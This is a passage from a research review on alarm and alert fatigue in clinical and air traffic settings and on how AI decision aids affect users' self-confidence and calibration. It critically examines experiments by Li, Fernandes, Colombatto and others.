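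Specially trained nurses examined 12,671 alarms for six important heart rhythm disturbances and judged 88.8% of them false. Even true alarms often required no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Newer counts are still high. Wunderlich, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units*, found about 122 alarms per bed per day in two standard units in Berlin and 151 in two COVID-19 units during the winter of 2020–21. Both numbers are lower than Drew's, but the monitors and counting methods differed, so the difference is weak evidence that alarms have become less frequent. Staff in the COVID-19 units also reported more alarm fatigue. The alarms may not be the only cause, since many of these staff had never worked in intensive care before and had to put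 on protective equipment each time they entered a room.

Many alarms are also very short. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. Waiting 30 seconds before sounding each alarm would have prevented most of them, but it would also have delayed alarms for babies who needed help.

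*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* reports that staff in three Swedish departments responded slightly more slowly when there were more alarms. They took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most urgent alarms and 132 seconds to confirm those at the next level. An extra 128 alarms per hour slowed confirmation of the most urgent alarms by one second, while only about five extra per hour caused the same delay at the next level. Staff seem to have kept prioritizing the most urgent alarms. The delays may not be due to fatigue, though, because a nurse who is dealing with one alarm can't confirm another, however alert she is.

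Prescribing software produces a different kind of alert, which a doctor usually has to accept or override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined earlier studies and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of warnings about drug interactions. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so the studies were almost certainly not judging the same thing.

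Many overrides are good decisions. Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden* covers a study at a large teaching hospital in which doctors overrode 73.3% of medication alerts. About 60% of those overrides were appropriate, so doctors inappropriately overrode about 29 of every 100 alerts. In intensive care, reviewers judged 81.6% of 2,448 overrides appropriate, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events*. The inappropriate overrides were linked to the six-fold increase in the headline.

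### False conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic control allows a more direct test of the cry-wolf effect, because radar records can show both whether an alert was true and whether the aircraft changed course. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 of these alerts from five facilities and found that 47% were false. The facilities with the most false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones, as would be expected if controllers had learned to ignore alerts. They also had no more cases of aircraft actually coming too close.

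Performance may have held up despite the false alerts because controllers were already watching the traffic and didn't need an alert to find a conflict. They had often acted before one appeared. This also limits the finding, because a controller who ignored every alert but spotted every conflict on the radar would look the same as one who took the alerts seriously. The comparison also covered only five facilities, which may have differed in traffic and staffing. Still, it is good evidence that many false alerts need not worsen performance when people have another source of information and time to use it.

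Other figures from air traffic control look worse but are less useful for testing whether false alarms reduce response. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for aircraft en route were nuisance alerts. They based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded, so the figures can't also show that nuisance alerts make people less likely to respond. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief.

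A larger share of alerts were false in part of West Africa's upper airspace. Experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). That is about one true alert every five or six months. Findings from Wickens's controllers can't show how people would respond to such a system, because about half of their alerts were true.

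### Does fatigue grow with exposure?

If repeated alerts wear people down, their response should decline over the months. *Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Computerized Decision Support System on Clinician Recommendations*, by Moja, Polo Friz and colleagues, reports a trial of 6,480 patients at an Italian hospital that looked for such a decline. Software checked each patient's record for problems, such as a drug dose too high for someone with failing kidneys. The researchers randomly chose half the patients and showed doctors the alerts for those patients only.

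Doctors resolved 38.0% of the problems when they saw the reminders and 33.7% when they didn't. Without the reminders, they would probably still have resolved most of the problems they fixed with them.

The trial reached its planned number of reminders in July 2016, after less than nine months, because the software produced far more than expected. The researchers continued until December to look for alert fatigue. The share of problems that doctors resolved rose from 25.3% in the first period to 38.9% in the second. Both figures include patients whose reminders nobody saw, so the gap between the two groups is a better test of fatigue than the overall rise. Fatigue would narrow that gap, but it did not change significantly (P = 0.47).

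This counts against the idea that alerts inevitably lose their effect within a year. But patients had a median of only three reminders per hospital stay, and the reminders did not interrupt the doctors' work. Their effect was also small from the start, so a partial decline would have been hard to detect. The same doctors treated both groups, and if they learned from the reminders and applied the lesson to everyone, the gap between the groups would have narrowed even without fatigue.

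In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguished two ideas about alert fatigue that people often confuse. One is that clinicians get too many alerts at once to pick out the useful ones. The other is that they gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York.

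The results supported the first idea. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Their likelihood of accepting a reminder also fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The study was observational, so clinicians who got more reminders may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The researchers also couldn't check whether each reminder was useful, so they used repetition as a stand-in for low usefulness.

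*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* shows a similar pattern for painkiller alerts based on patients' genes. Clinicians overrode 34% to 40% of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024, with no significant trend. Overrides were more common where there had been more alerts and for patients who had taken such painkillers before. A doctor may reasonably worry less about a drug that a patient has already tolerated.

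However, Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study of alerts inviting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Those alerts served research more than the patient being seen, and doctors may simply have become less willing to help. On the whole, the number of alerts that arrive together and the number that are repeats seem to matter more than how long people have had the system.

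In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some doctors described less fatigue from alerts that were of little use, because they no longer relied on them. A questionnaire about fatigue could therefore give a reassuring result even in a hospital where everybody has stopped reading the alerts.

### Does response recover when there are fewer alarms?

Reducing false alarms should help people take the remaining alarms more seriously, but this is hard to show from overall override rates. Ancker and colleagues mention a study in which the overall rate fell after a hospital removed irrelevant alerts. That can happen without any change in behaviour. Suppose doctors see 100 alerts, of which 60 are irrelevant and 40 useful, and they override all the irrelevant ones and half of the useful ones, or 80% in total. If the hospital removes the 60 irrelevant alerts, the rate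 falls to 50%, although doctors still ignore half of the useful ones. To find out whether behaviour has changed, researchers have to compare responses to the same useful alerts before and after the removal.

*Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes how a hospital system in Rochester, New York, tried both reducing an alert and replacing it. The alert interrupted staff who opened the record of a patient with possible COVID-19 symptoms, to prompt them to order infection precautions. It appeared about 8,200 times a week, yet only 23% of admitted patients with symptoms had the right orders. In February 2023, the hospital system began requiring two symptoms instead of one to trigger the alert. Alerts became less frequent, but the share of patients with the right orders fell to 14%.

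This does not show that doctors became even less responsive, because patients with only one symptom no longer triggered an alert, and some doctors may have missed a prompt they would have followed. About seven weeks later, the hospital removed the alert from its emergency and inpatient areas and had the software add the precautions automatically when a doctor ordered a COVID-19 test for a patient with symptoms. The share with the right orders rose to 61%, and the average delay between the test and the precautions disappeared almost immediately. Alerts across the hospital system, including the clinics that kept the old version, fell by about 80%.

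The patients were better protected, but probably because of the automatic orders rather than because doctors had become attentive again. Changes in the pandemic may also have contributed, which can't be ruled out because the hospital had no comparison group. The results don't show whether the same doctors became more responsive to other alerts.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies, and some units had disabled alarms because staff could not keep up with them. When a hospital switches off prompts against unnecessary tests, researchers can see whether doctors still avoid those tests, but they can no longer measure how doctors respond to the prompts. How quickly people recover from a long run of false alarms is therefore largely unknown. A laboratory experiment could find out by giving people a false-alarm-prone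 aid like Dixon's, replacing it with an accurate one, and timing their responses to each true alarm afterwards.

There is even less evidence about self-confidence. The hospital and air traffic studies counted alarms, overrides and orders, and recorded response times and reports of fatigue. A doctor who overrides more alerts may have become more confident in their own prescribing or may merely trust the software less, but the computer records the override the same way in both cases. To tell the difference, a hospital would need confidence ratings from its doctors before and after it reduced the alerts.

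## How does a decision aid change confidence while it is in use?

People often decide whether to use a decision aid by comparing it with themselves. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied this choice with a simulated pasteurisation plant that people could run by hand or leave to automatic control. People tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than themselves, and manual control when they had more confidence in themselves. Lee wrote his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), on the subject.

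Suppose an operator rates her trust in the automation at 7 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 5, so she leaves the automation on. If a fault lowers her trust to 6, she still leaves it on, but if her trust falls to 4, she takes over. She would also take over if practice raised her self-confidence to 8, even if the automation had never failed.

Newer experiments mostly fit this account. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles and then saw an AI's answer. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that someone would switch to a conflicting AI answer were about 42% lower. The main exception is a chess study by Leah Chong and colleagues (2022), in which players accepted or rejected an AI's suggested moves mainly according to their self-confidence, and their confidence in the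 AI mattered little. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) suggests that this is because a bare chess move gives people little to judge the AI by.

Using an aid can also change self-confidence, which then affects how much people use the aid.

### Credit, blame and comparison

Someone working with an aid sees mostly joint results and has to guess how much they contributed to each. When a doctor and her software reach the right diagnosis, she may credit herself with the software's success and become more confident. Something similar seems to happen when people search the web, since they rate their own knowledge more highly afterwards.

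When the joint result is wrong, a user may blame herself for the software's mistake, as Chong and colleagues described among their chess players. This could create a vicious circle because, on Lee and Moray's account, someone who loses self-confidence after following bad advice has more reason to follow the same source's next piece of advice.

If the doctor believes that the software reads scans better than she does, she may also trust her own reading less, even before she sees the software's suggestion.

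Some changes in confidence are justified. Suppose the doctor is 70% sure of a yes-or-no diagnosis, and software that is right 80% of the time independently gives the same answer. By Bayes' rule:

P(right | agreement) = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90

If the software agrees with her, she should be about 90% sure of her answer. If it disagrees, the chance that she was right falls to 37%, so she should switch and be 63% sure of the new answer. Over many such cases, her average confidence and her accuracy would both rise from 70% to 80%. On her own, she would still be right only 70% of the time, so she should be 70% confident when the software is down. The calculation assumes that she and the software make unrelated mistakes. If both struggle with the same scans, agreement should reassure her less.

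A study therefore needs to establish whether people became more confident in the answers they reached with the aid or in what they could do without it.

### Taking and declining AI advice

In Colombatto's first experiment, 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before and after each plan, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. They could press a button to see a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance, and they did so for 81% of the events. They used the button more often when they had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves, as Lee and Moray would have expected.

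People who declined the advice ended up more confident in their own planning than people who took it. The difference was about 0.19 standard deviations among those with average confidence beforehand, and larger among those who had started out unsure. People who declined may have learned that they could manage alone, or they may have wanted to justify refusing help. The two groups may also have differed in ways that a single rating beforehand did not capture.

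In the second experiment, rather than letting participants choose whether to see the AI's plans, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the 300 participants to see them for the middle two of four events. All participants planned the first and last events alone. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that seeing the advice raised people's self-confidence, but their figures give only weak support for this. Average self-confidence after planning was the same in both groups (p = .999). Ratings before and after planning matched less closely with advice (slope = 0.68) than without it (slope = 0.79; p = .042 for the difference).

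A flatter slope around the same average means that advice raised self-confidence among people who had been unsure and lowered it among people who had been sure, compared with the group without advice. People who copied more of the AI's plan reported more self-confidence afterwards, as they would if they were taking credit for it. But they chose how much to copy, so the copying may not have caused the confidence. Advice had a clearer effect on trust, since people who saw it ended up more confident in the AI.

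Some increase in confidence would have been reasonable, because plans made with advice covered about 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for plans made without it. However, the researchers had secretly deleted three important steps from the AI's plans, and people who saw those plans included fewer of the deleted steps (18% instead of 25%).

Before the last event, which everyone planned alone, the two groups were equally confident in themselves, so any effect of the advice had not carried over. This is a weak test, because people had seen only two AI plans and the last event was a different kind of event.

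### Better scores and poor self-assessment

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on every question. On average, they got about 13 right but thought they had got 16 or 17. People who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study averaged between 9 and 10.

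The researchers also asked them, before and after the test, how they would do without the AI and how the AI would do alone:

| Questions right out of 20 | Prediction before | Estimate after | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with the AI | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| Person without the AI | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 (earlier study) |
| AI alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

Most of the overestimate was there before anyone had answered a question, and working with the AI added only about half a point. People's estimates of how they would have done without the AI hardly changed, although they should have risen if people were crediting themselves with its success. Participants seem mainly to have overrated the AI and expected to do nearly as well as it did. However, they answered the same questions twice within about 40 minutes, so some may have repeated their earlier figure.

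They also had only a rough sense of which answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. The chance that they were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one was only 0.62. The AI may have had little to do with this, because everyone in this experiment used it and the questions were hard. Fernandes and colleagues report the same overall pattern in a second experiment with 452 people, which added a group without AI and paid people for accurate self-assessment.

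HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from a Finnish research institute, describes a study whose participants overestimated their performance on average. It quotes a comment that "they all" did so, but some judged their scores very accurately. Participants who knew more about AI technology overestimated slightly more (a correlation of 0.21).

Confidence may also depend on what the AI shows people. In Cohen's puzzle experiment, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, and they could revise their answer and confidence each time:

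| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. No group got a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so the extra time may have contributed to the rise in confidence. Explanations can also improve accuracy. In a separate experiment by Cohen and colleagues with law school admission questions, people who saw a language model's explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers.

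### Clinicians' confidence

Clinicians also tend to report more confidence with an aid, but the studies are small. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that underlines possible signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. Each of 21 clinicians and trainees decided whether to refer four children for an autism evaluation, two with the software and two without. On a scale from 0 ("not confident") to 2 ("very confident"), their confidence averaged 1.33 with the software and 1.09 without it.

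The p value for this difference was .058, meaning that if the software had no effect, about 6 in 100 such studies would find a difference at least this large by chance. The usual cut-off for significance is 5 in 100. The paper describes clinicians as "significantly" more confident with the software in its discussion, but its results section describes the difference as a "strong trend" and misprints the p value as 0.58. A p value just above the cut-off doesn't show that the software had no effect. The exact value is also not very reliable, because the analysis treated the 84 decisions as unrelated although each person made four of them.

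Most of the rise came from people who had not finished their medical training. Their average confidence rose from 0.70 to 1.15, while that of fully trained clinicians rose from 1.45 to 1.50. Trainees may have more to gain from reassurance, or the trained clinicians may have had little room to rise on such a short scale. The difference between the two groups' gains could also be due to chance.

Accuracy did not rise with confidence. Participants made the right decision in 24 of 42 cases with the software and 28 of 42 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were also about as confident when the software's suggestion was wrong (1.40) as when it was right (1.31), although only ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion.

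Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, collected far more decisions, but from only ten radiology residents. The residents first rated mammograms of 223 breasts on their own. Four weeks later, they reviewed the same images while seeing an AI's findings and their own earlier ratings. Their average confidence rose from 3.95 to 4.16 out of 5. Confidence increased in 372 of the 2,230 readings and decreased in 57.

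In 325 readings, residents changed their confidence but not the BI-RADS category. When Cîrlig and colleagues asked why, residents chose "trust in AI over initial judgment" for 271 of these changes. That reason fits poorly with keeping the initial category, and residents may have chosen it because the form offered only two others: that the AI had highlighted an overlooked finding, and "other/unclear". No option specifically covered residents who felt surer because the AI agreed with them, so the figure doesn't show that residents had stopped trusting their own judgment.

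The calculation with Bayes' rule showed that feeling surer after such agreement can be sensible. It is harder to say whether the residents' confidence rose by the right amount. They chose exactly the same category as two experts in 46.6% of readings before and only 47.6% after. But they recognised more of the readings that the experts found suspicious enough to consider a biopsy, 72% before and 82% after. No group reviewed the images a second time without the AI, so some of the added confidence may have come from seeing them again.

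### When a machine lowers confidence

Other experiments have found the opposite. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell*, Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues (2024) showed 14 people two patches of moving dots and asked which patch was moving closer to vertical. Participants said whether they were sure of their answer, then saw a partner's answer and could change their own. They believed the partner was another person in some blocks and a machine in others. Both partners were fictitious and equally accurate.

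Participants said they were sure on 59% of trials with the supposed machine and 63% with the supposed human, although their first answers were about equally accurate with both. They reported their confidence before seeing the partner's answer, so neither disagreement nor a joint mistake on that trial could have lowered it. The most likely explanation is that they compared themselves with the machine. In Dolan (2025), *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence*, Sanchez speculates that participants assumed the machine was better at the task, although the researchers had told them otherwise. They may have lowered their confidence to make themselves more willing to follow it.

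If so, the lower confidence may have been useful. When the partner disagreed, participants changed their answers 54% of the time with the machine and 35% with the human. Because the partner was usually right, participants' final answers were more accurate with the machine (87%) than with the human (82%). However, nobody did the task without a partner, so Sanchez and colleagues can't tell whether the supposed machine lowered confidence or the supposed human raised it. A difference of four points among 14 people also needs to be replicated.

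Soleimanof and Neufeld (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion*, report that people sometimes became less confident after an AI advised them on how to judge another person's behaviour. Disagreement with the advice could explain the drop. Judgements of character are also hard to check, which may make an outside opinion more unsettling than it would be on a logic question.

Whether confidence rises or falls probably depends on when researchers measure it and on whether the aid agrees with the person. Before the advice appears, a person who expects the machine to be better may feel less sure. Once it appears, confidence should rise if the aid agrees and fall if it disagrees. Most of Cîrlig's residents kept their original category, which suggests that the AI often gave them no strong reason to change it. In Cohen's puzzles, average confidence barely changed after the AI's answer, perhaps because rises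 and falls cancelled out. Li and colleagues showed that the confidence an AI displays also affects the person's confidence. To distinguish these influences, researchers would have to report changes in confidence separately for cases of agreement and disagreement.

### Does AI separate self-assessment from skill?

Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that AI improves what people produce much more than it improves what they understand. People then judge themselves by the product, so their self-assessment rises with the quality of the work while their calibration stagnates or gets worse. Koch calls this "AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling" and proposes it as an alternative to the popular claim that AI worsens the Dunning–Kruger effect, the pattern in many tasks where the people who do worst overestimate themselves most.

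The argument relies most on Fernandes's experiments, in which the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared among people using AI. The effect may have disappeared partly because their scores were so similar. In the first experiment, more than half of the participants got 14, 15 or 16 questions right and none got more, probably because they were all using the same chatbot. When scores are this close together, researchers are less likely to find a difference between strong and weak performers.

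The same experiment supports one part of Koch's account and casts doubt on another. People produced better answers with the AI and overestimated how good those answers were. But if they had judged their own ability by those answers, their estimates of how they would do without the AI should have risen, and those estimates stayed at about 11.6. They misjudged mainly the AI and the work they did with it.

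Koch cites an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. He suggests that people may mistake following a fluent explanation for understanding the subject. That is plausible, but the experiment as he describes it measured only people's confidence in the AI's answers, not their confidence in themselves.

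Koch expects less decoupling among people with expertise or outside feedback, and more among those who judge by fluency. He does not claim that everyone becomes overconfident. He acknowledges that the direct evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks and that many of the studies test only one part of his account.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) provides some evidence against the stronger version of the claim. In its experiment, 704 people, some of whom had worked with an AI, predicted how many of six questions they would get right on a final test. On average, every group did better than it had predicted. People who had worked without AI underestimated their score by 0.93 questions, and those who had used an AI with no special safeguards underestimated theirs by 0.53. The differences among the five groups could be due to chance. If the AI did raise people's confidence in themselves,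 it made their predictions more accurate.

The groups also didn't differ significantly in metacognitive sensitivity, which was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with the ordinary AI. In Fernandes's experiment it was 0.62 on the same measure. The comparison between groups excluded the more than 40% of participants who got all or none of the questions right, so it could have missed a modest effect.

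## Does confidence stay aligned with an AI after the AI is removed?

In an experiment by Li and colleagues, people's self-confidence moved slightly closer to an AI's confidence when they worked with it, and was still closer when they went back to working alone. Moving toward the confidence of a partner or an AI is called confidence alignment. The experiment is the most direct evidence that an AI can affect self-confidence after it is withdrawn. But it had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the change the AI caused.

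### The income experiment

Li and colleagues recruited 270 adults in the United States to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight facts, such as age, occupation and years of education. Participants answered with a slider that recorded their prediction and their confidence in it, from 51% to 100%. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone, with new profiles each time. The researchers expected the study to take about 30 minutes.

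The AI was a conventional machine-learning model rather than a chatbot, and it showed a prediction and a confidence level for each profile. The researchers chose the 40 profiles so that the AI would get 32 right (80%) and have an average confidence of 80.40%, which made it close to well calibrated. Participants' own predictions were right 63.85% of the time.

A third of the participants used the AI as an adviser and could revise their prediction after seeing its answer. Another third worked with it as a peer, and whichever of the two was more confident made the joint decision. The rest watched the AI make every decision. Half of each group learned after every prediction, in all three stages, whether they had been right.

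In all three roles, participants stated their own prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's answer. The AI's agreement with a prediction would often have been a good reason to feel surer of it, but it came too late to affect that first confidence rating. Any influence the AI had on these first ratings came from what participants had seen on earlier profiles.

The researchers measured alignment as the distance between each person's average confidence in a stage and 80.40%. Someone who averaged 72% was 8.4 points away, and so was someone who averaged 88.8%. The table shows how this distance changed from the first stage, in standard deviations. A negative number means people moved closer to the AI.

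| Participants | While using the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.42 | −0.30 |
| Without feedback | −0.53 | −0.41 |
| With feedback | −0.32 | −0.18 (not significant) |

About 70% of the overall change remained after the AI was removed. Among participants who got feedback, the remaining change could have been due to chance (p = .092), but it was in the same direction, so feedback may have reduced the lasting effect without eliminating it. These participants learned from the feedback that they were wrong more than a third of the time, which gave them good reason not to be 80% confident.

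The AI's role made no detectable difference. Even people who only watched the AI decide seem to have moved toward its confidence.

These changes were probably small in percentage points. During the AI stage, the 90 people who had the AI as an adviser gave first ratings that differed from its confidence by an average of 7.9 points, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. If the standard deviation was similar in the other groups and stages, the lasting change of 0.30 standard deviations was about one and a half points.

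The same 90 people's confidence was much closer to the AI's, within 3.0 points on average, when they rated their final decisions after seeing its advice. The gap was smaller when their final decision agreed with the AI (3.3 points) than when it didn't (6.8 points). This alignment is partly sensible, because someone who adopts the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time should be about as confident as the AI. But those ratings describe confidence in a joint decision, so they are weak evidence of how people judge their own work once the AI is gone.

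### Four types of user

Participants' accuracy hardly changed from stage to stage (p = .87). If their confidence changed while their accuracy didn't, their calibration must have changed too, and whether it got better or worse depended on whether they started out overconfident or underconfident.

Suppose a woman gets 64% of her predictions right and is 72% confident on average, so she is overconfident by 8 points. She then works with an AI whose confidence averages 80%, and her own average rises to 76%. Her confidence is now 4 points closer to the AI's, but if her own accuracy is still 64%, she is overconfident by 12 points. If her confidence falls to 75% after the AI is removed and her accuracy remains the same, she is still overconfident by 11 points.

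Li and colleagues distinguished four types of user, and this woman belongs to the most common type. The table gives an invented example of each type, in which the person's confidence moves 4 points toward the AI's confidence of 80%. The last two columns show the actual number of participants of each type.

| Type of user | Accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in gap (points) | With the AI | After the AI |
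|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, less confident than the AI | 64% | 72% → 76% | 8 → 12 | 201 | 194 |
| Overconfident, more confident than the AI | 64% | 90% → 86% | 26 → 22 | 25 | 29 |
| Underconfident, less confident than the AI | 68% | 60% → 64% | 8 → 4 | 44 | 47 |
| Underconfident, more confident than the AI | 92% | 88% → 84% | 4 → 8 | 0 | 0 |

Moving toward the AI's confidence helps an underconfident person who is less confident than the AI, but only up to a point. If the confidence of the person in the third row rose all the way to 80%, he would be overconfident by 12 points, which is worse than being underconfident by 8.

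The researchers tested this account with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is higher when calibration is worse. Among overconfident people who were less confident than the AI, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's had a higher ECE. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between ECE and distance from the AI's confidence was −0.80 during the AI stage and −0.72 afterwards.

These correlations are strong, but they follow almost directly from arithmetic. If two overconfident people are equally accurate, the more confident one must be more overconfident, whether or not either has used an AI. The researchers also sorted people by their confidence and accuracy within each stage, so the 201 would include someone who started out underconfident and rose past her own accuracy, as well as people who had been overconfident all along. The counts therefore don't show how many people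 the AI made worse calibrated. To find that out, the researchers would have to compare each person's ECE before and after.

While the AI was in use, poorer calibration was associated with less accurate joint decisions. The correlation between a person's ECE and the accuracy of the final decisions was −0.22 when the AI was an adviser and −0.43 when it was a peer. The peer arrangement is especially vulnerable to poor calibration because the more confident answer becomes the final decision. If a person is right 64% of the time and the AI 80%, but both are equally confident, the person will often overrule the AI.

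### Did confidence lose its link with accuracy?

Before people used the AI, the more accurate ones tended to be more confident, with a correlation of 0.172. The correlation was 0.058 while they used the AI and 0.025 afterwards, and neither differed significantly from zero. Li and colleagues conclude that the link between confidence and accuracy was disrupted and that calibration got worse overall.

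The link between accuracy and confidence was very weak to begin with. At a correlation of 0.172, differences in accuracy accounted for about 3% of the differences in confidence. The fall to 0.025 is also weaker evidence of a real change than the loss of statistical significance suggests. By a rough calculation that treats the stages as separate samples of 270 people, a difference this large would occur by chance nearly one time in ten.

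Participants also differed little in accuracy. The standard deviation was 5.3 points over all 120 predictions, and luck alone could produce one of up to about 4.4 points. Most of the differences in accuracy may therefore be luck, and if so, confidence can't track them closely.

The correlations also compare people with one another, so they don't show whether anyone's metacognitive sensitivity changed. Someone could become 4 points more confident about everything and still be just as good at telling which predictions were likely to be wrong.

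### Practice can look like alignment

All 270 participants used the AI and saw the same 40 confidence levels from it. Most were less confident than the AI, so anything that made people generally more confident would also have brought them closer to it. Practice could have had this effect. In the study of people judging whether they could fit through doorways, confidence rose over repeated blocks without any decision aid.

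Li and colleagues cite the lack of improvement in accuracy as evidence against a learning effect. This suggests that participants weren't getting better at the task, but they may still have felt more confident as it became familiar.

Their better answer is that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which would not happen if practice raised everyone's confidence. But regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the middle, could explain those decreases.

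Suppose three people all have a usual confidence of 74%, but chance pushes one up to 82% and another down to 66% in the first stage. In the next stage, their luck is reversed, and practice adds 3 points for everyone. None of them has any contact with an AI:

| Person | First stage | Next stage | First distance from 80% | Next distance from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky at first | 82% | 69% | 2 | 11 |
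| Average | 74% | 77% | 6 | 3 |
| Unlucky at first | 66% | 85% | 14 | 5 |
| Average of the three | 74% | 77% | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Confidence fell for the person who started above 80% and rose for the other two, and the average distance from 80% shrank by one percentage point. Someone who saw only these numbers might conclude that an AI with 80% confidence had moved people's confidence closer to its own.

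Practice and regression to the mean together can produce both the smaller average distance and the drop in some people's ratings. Regression alone could not have reduced the distance. Without the 3 points from practice, the next stage would have had the same three ratings in a different order, and the average distance would still have been 7.3.

When the AI was removed, people's confidence moved slightly away from the AI's again (by 0.12 standard deviations, p = .002), which is the best evidence against this explanation. Further practice should have brought their confidence closer to the AI's or left it where it was. One would expect a partial return if the AI had influenced them and the influence was fading.

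However, each stage used different profiles, and the researchers picked those for the AI stage by hand. If those profiles merely looked easier, people would have been more confident during that stage and less confident afterwards. Accuracy was similar in all stages, which suggests the profiles were about equally hard, but people can find a question easy and still get it wrong.

The effect of feedback also does not show whether people copy an AI's confidence or grow confident from practice, because people who keep learning that they are wrong have less reason to do either.

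Li and colleagues also mention that people who had the AI as a peer could have raised their confidence to make their own answer win. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because people who only watched the AI had no such motive and the results did not differ significantly between roles.

The AI probably had some influence, but this experiment can't show how much of the lasting change it caused. A better experiment would randomly assign people to an AI that averages 65% confidence, one that averages 95%, or no AI. If people align with the AI, the first two groups' confidence should diverge and remain different after the AI is removed. If practice is responsible, all three groups should become more confident by about the same amount.

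Some later summaries imply that different participants saw AIs with different levels of confidence. Koch writes that participants who had interacted with "high-confidence AI" kept their elevated self-confidence afterwards, but there was no such group. NUS Computing's *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us* (2025), a feature from the university where Li works, contrasts a "very confident AI" with one that showed hesitation. The AI's confidence varied from profile to profile, but all participants saw the same mixture. The feature also says that people made their predictions after seeing the AI's, although they gave their own prediction and confidence first.

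*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) comes a little closer to such a comparison. Some participants had an AI that withheld part of its advice, and were told that the advice it did give was high-confidence. Their confidence in their own first answers did not differ significantly from that of the other participants (p = .76). This is weak evidence against the idea that merely expecting confident advice makes people surer of themselves, but the experiment varied whether the AI gave advice, not how confident it appeared.

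### Confident and unsure human partners

Birkbeck, University of London's *Confidence is contagious, scientists find* describes several experiments on human partners, with more than 200 participants in total, published in *Current Biology*. People judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and rated their confidence, sometimes alone and sometimes with a partner who also gave ratings. An algorithm controlled the partner and made it consistently confident or consistently unsure.

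People became more confident with a confident partner and less confident with an unsure one, and the difference remained when they judged alone again. Practice can't explain the difference, because it should have affected people the same way whichever partner they had. The Birkbeck experiments therefore support confidence alignment more strongly than the income experiment does.

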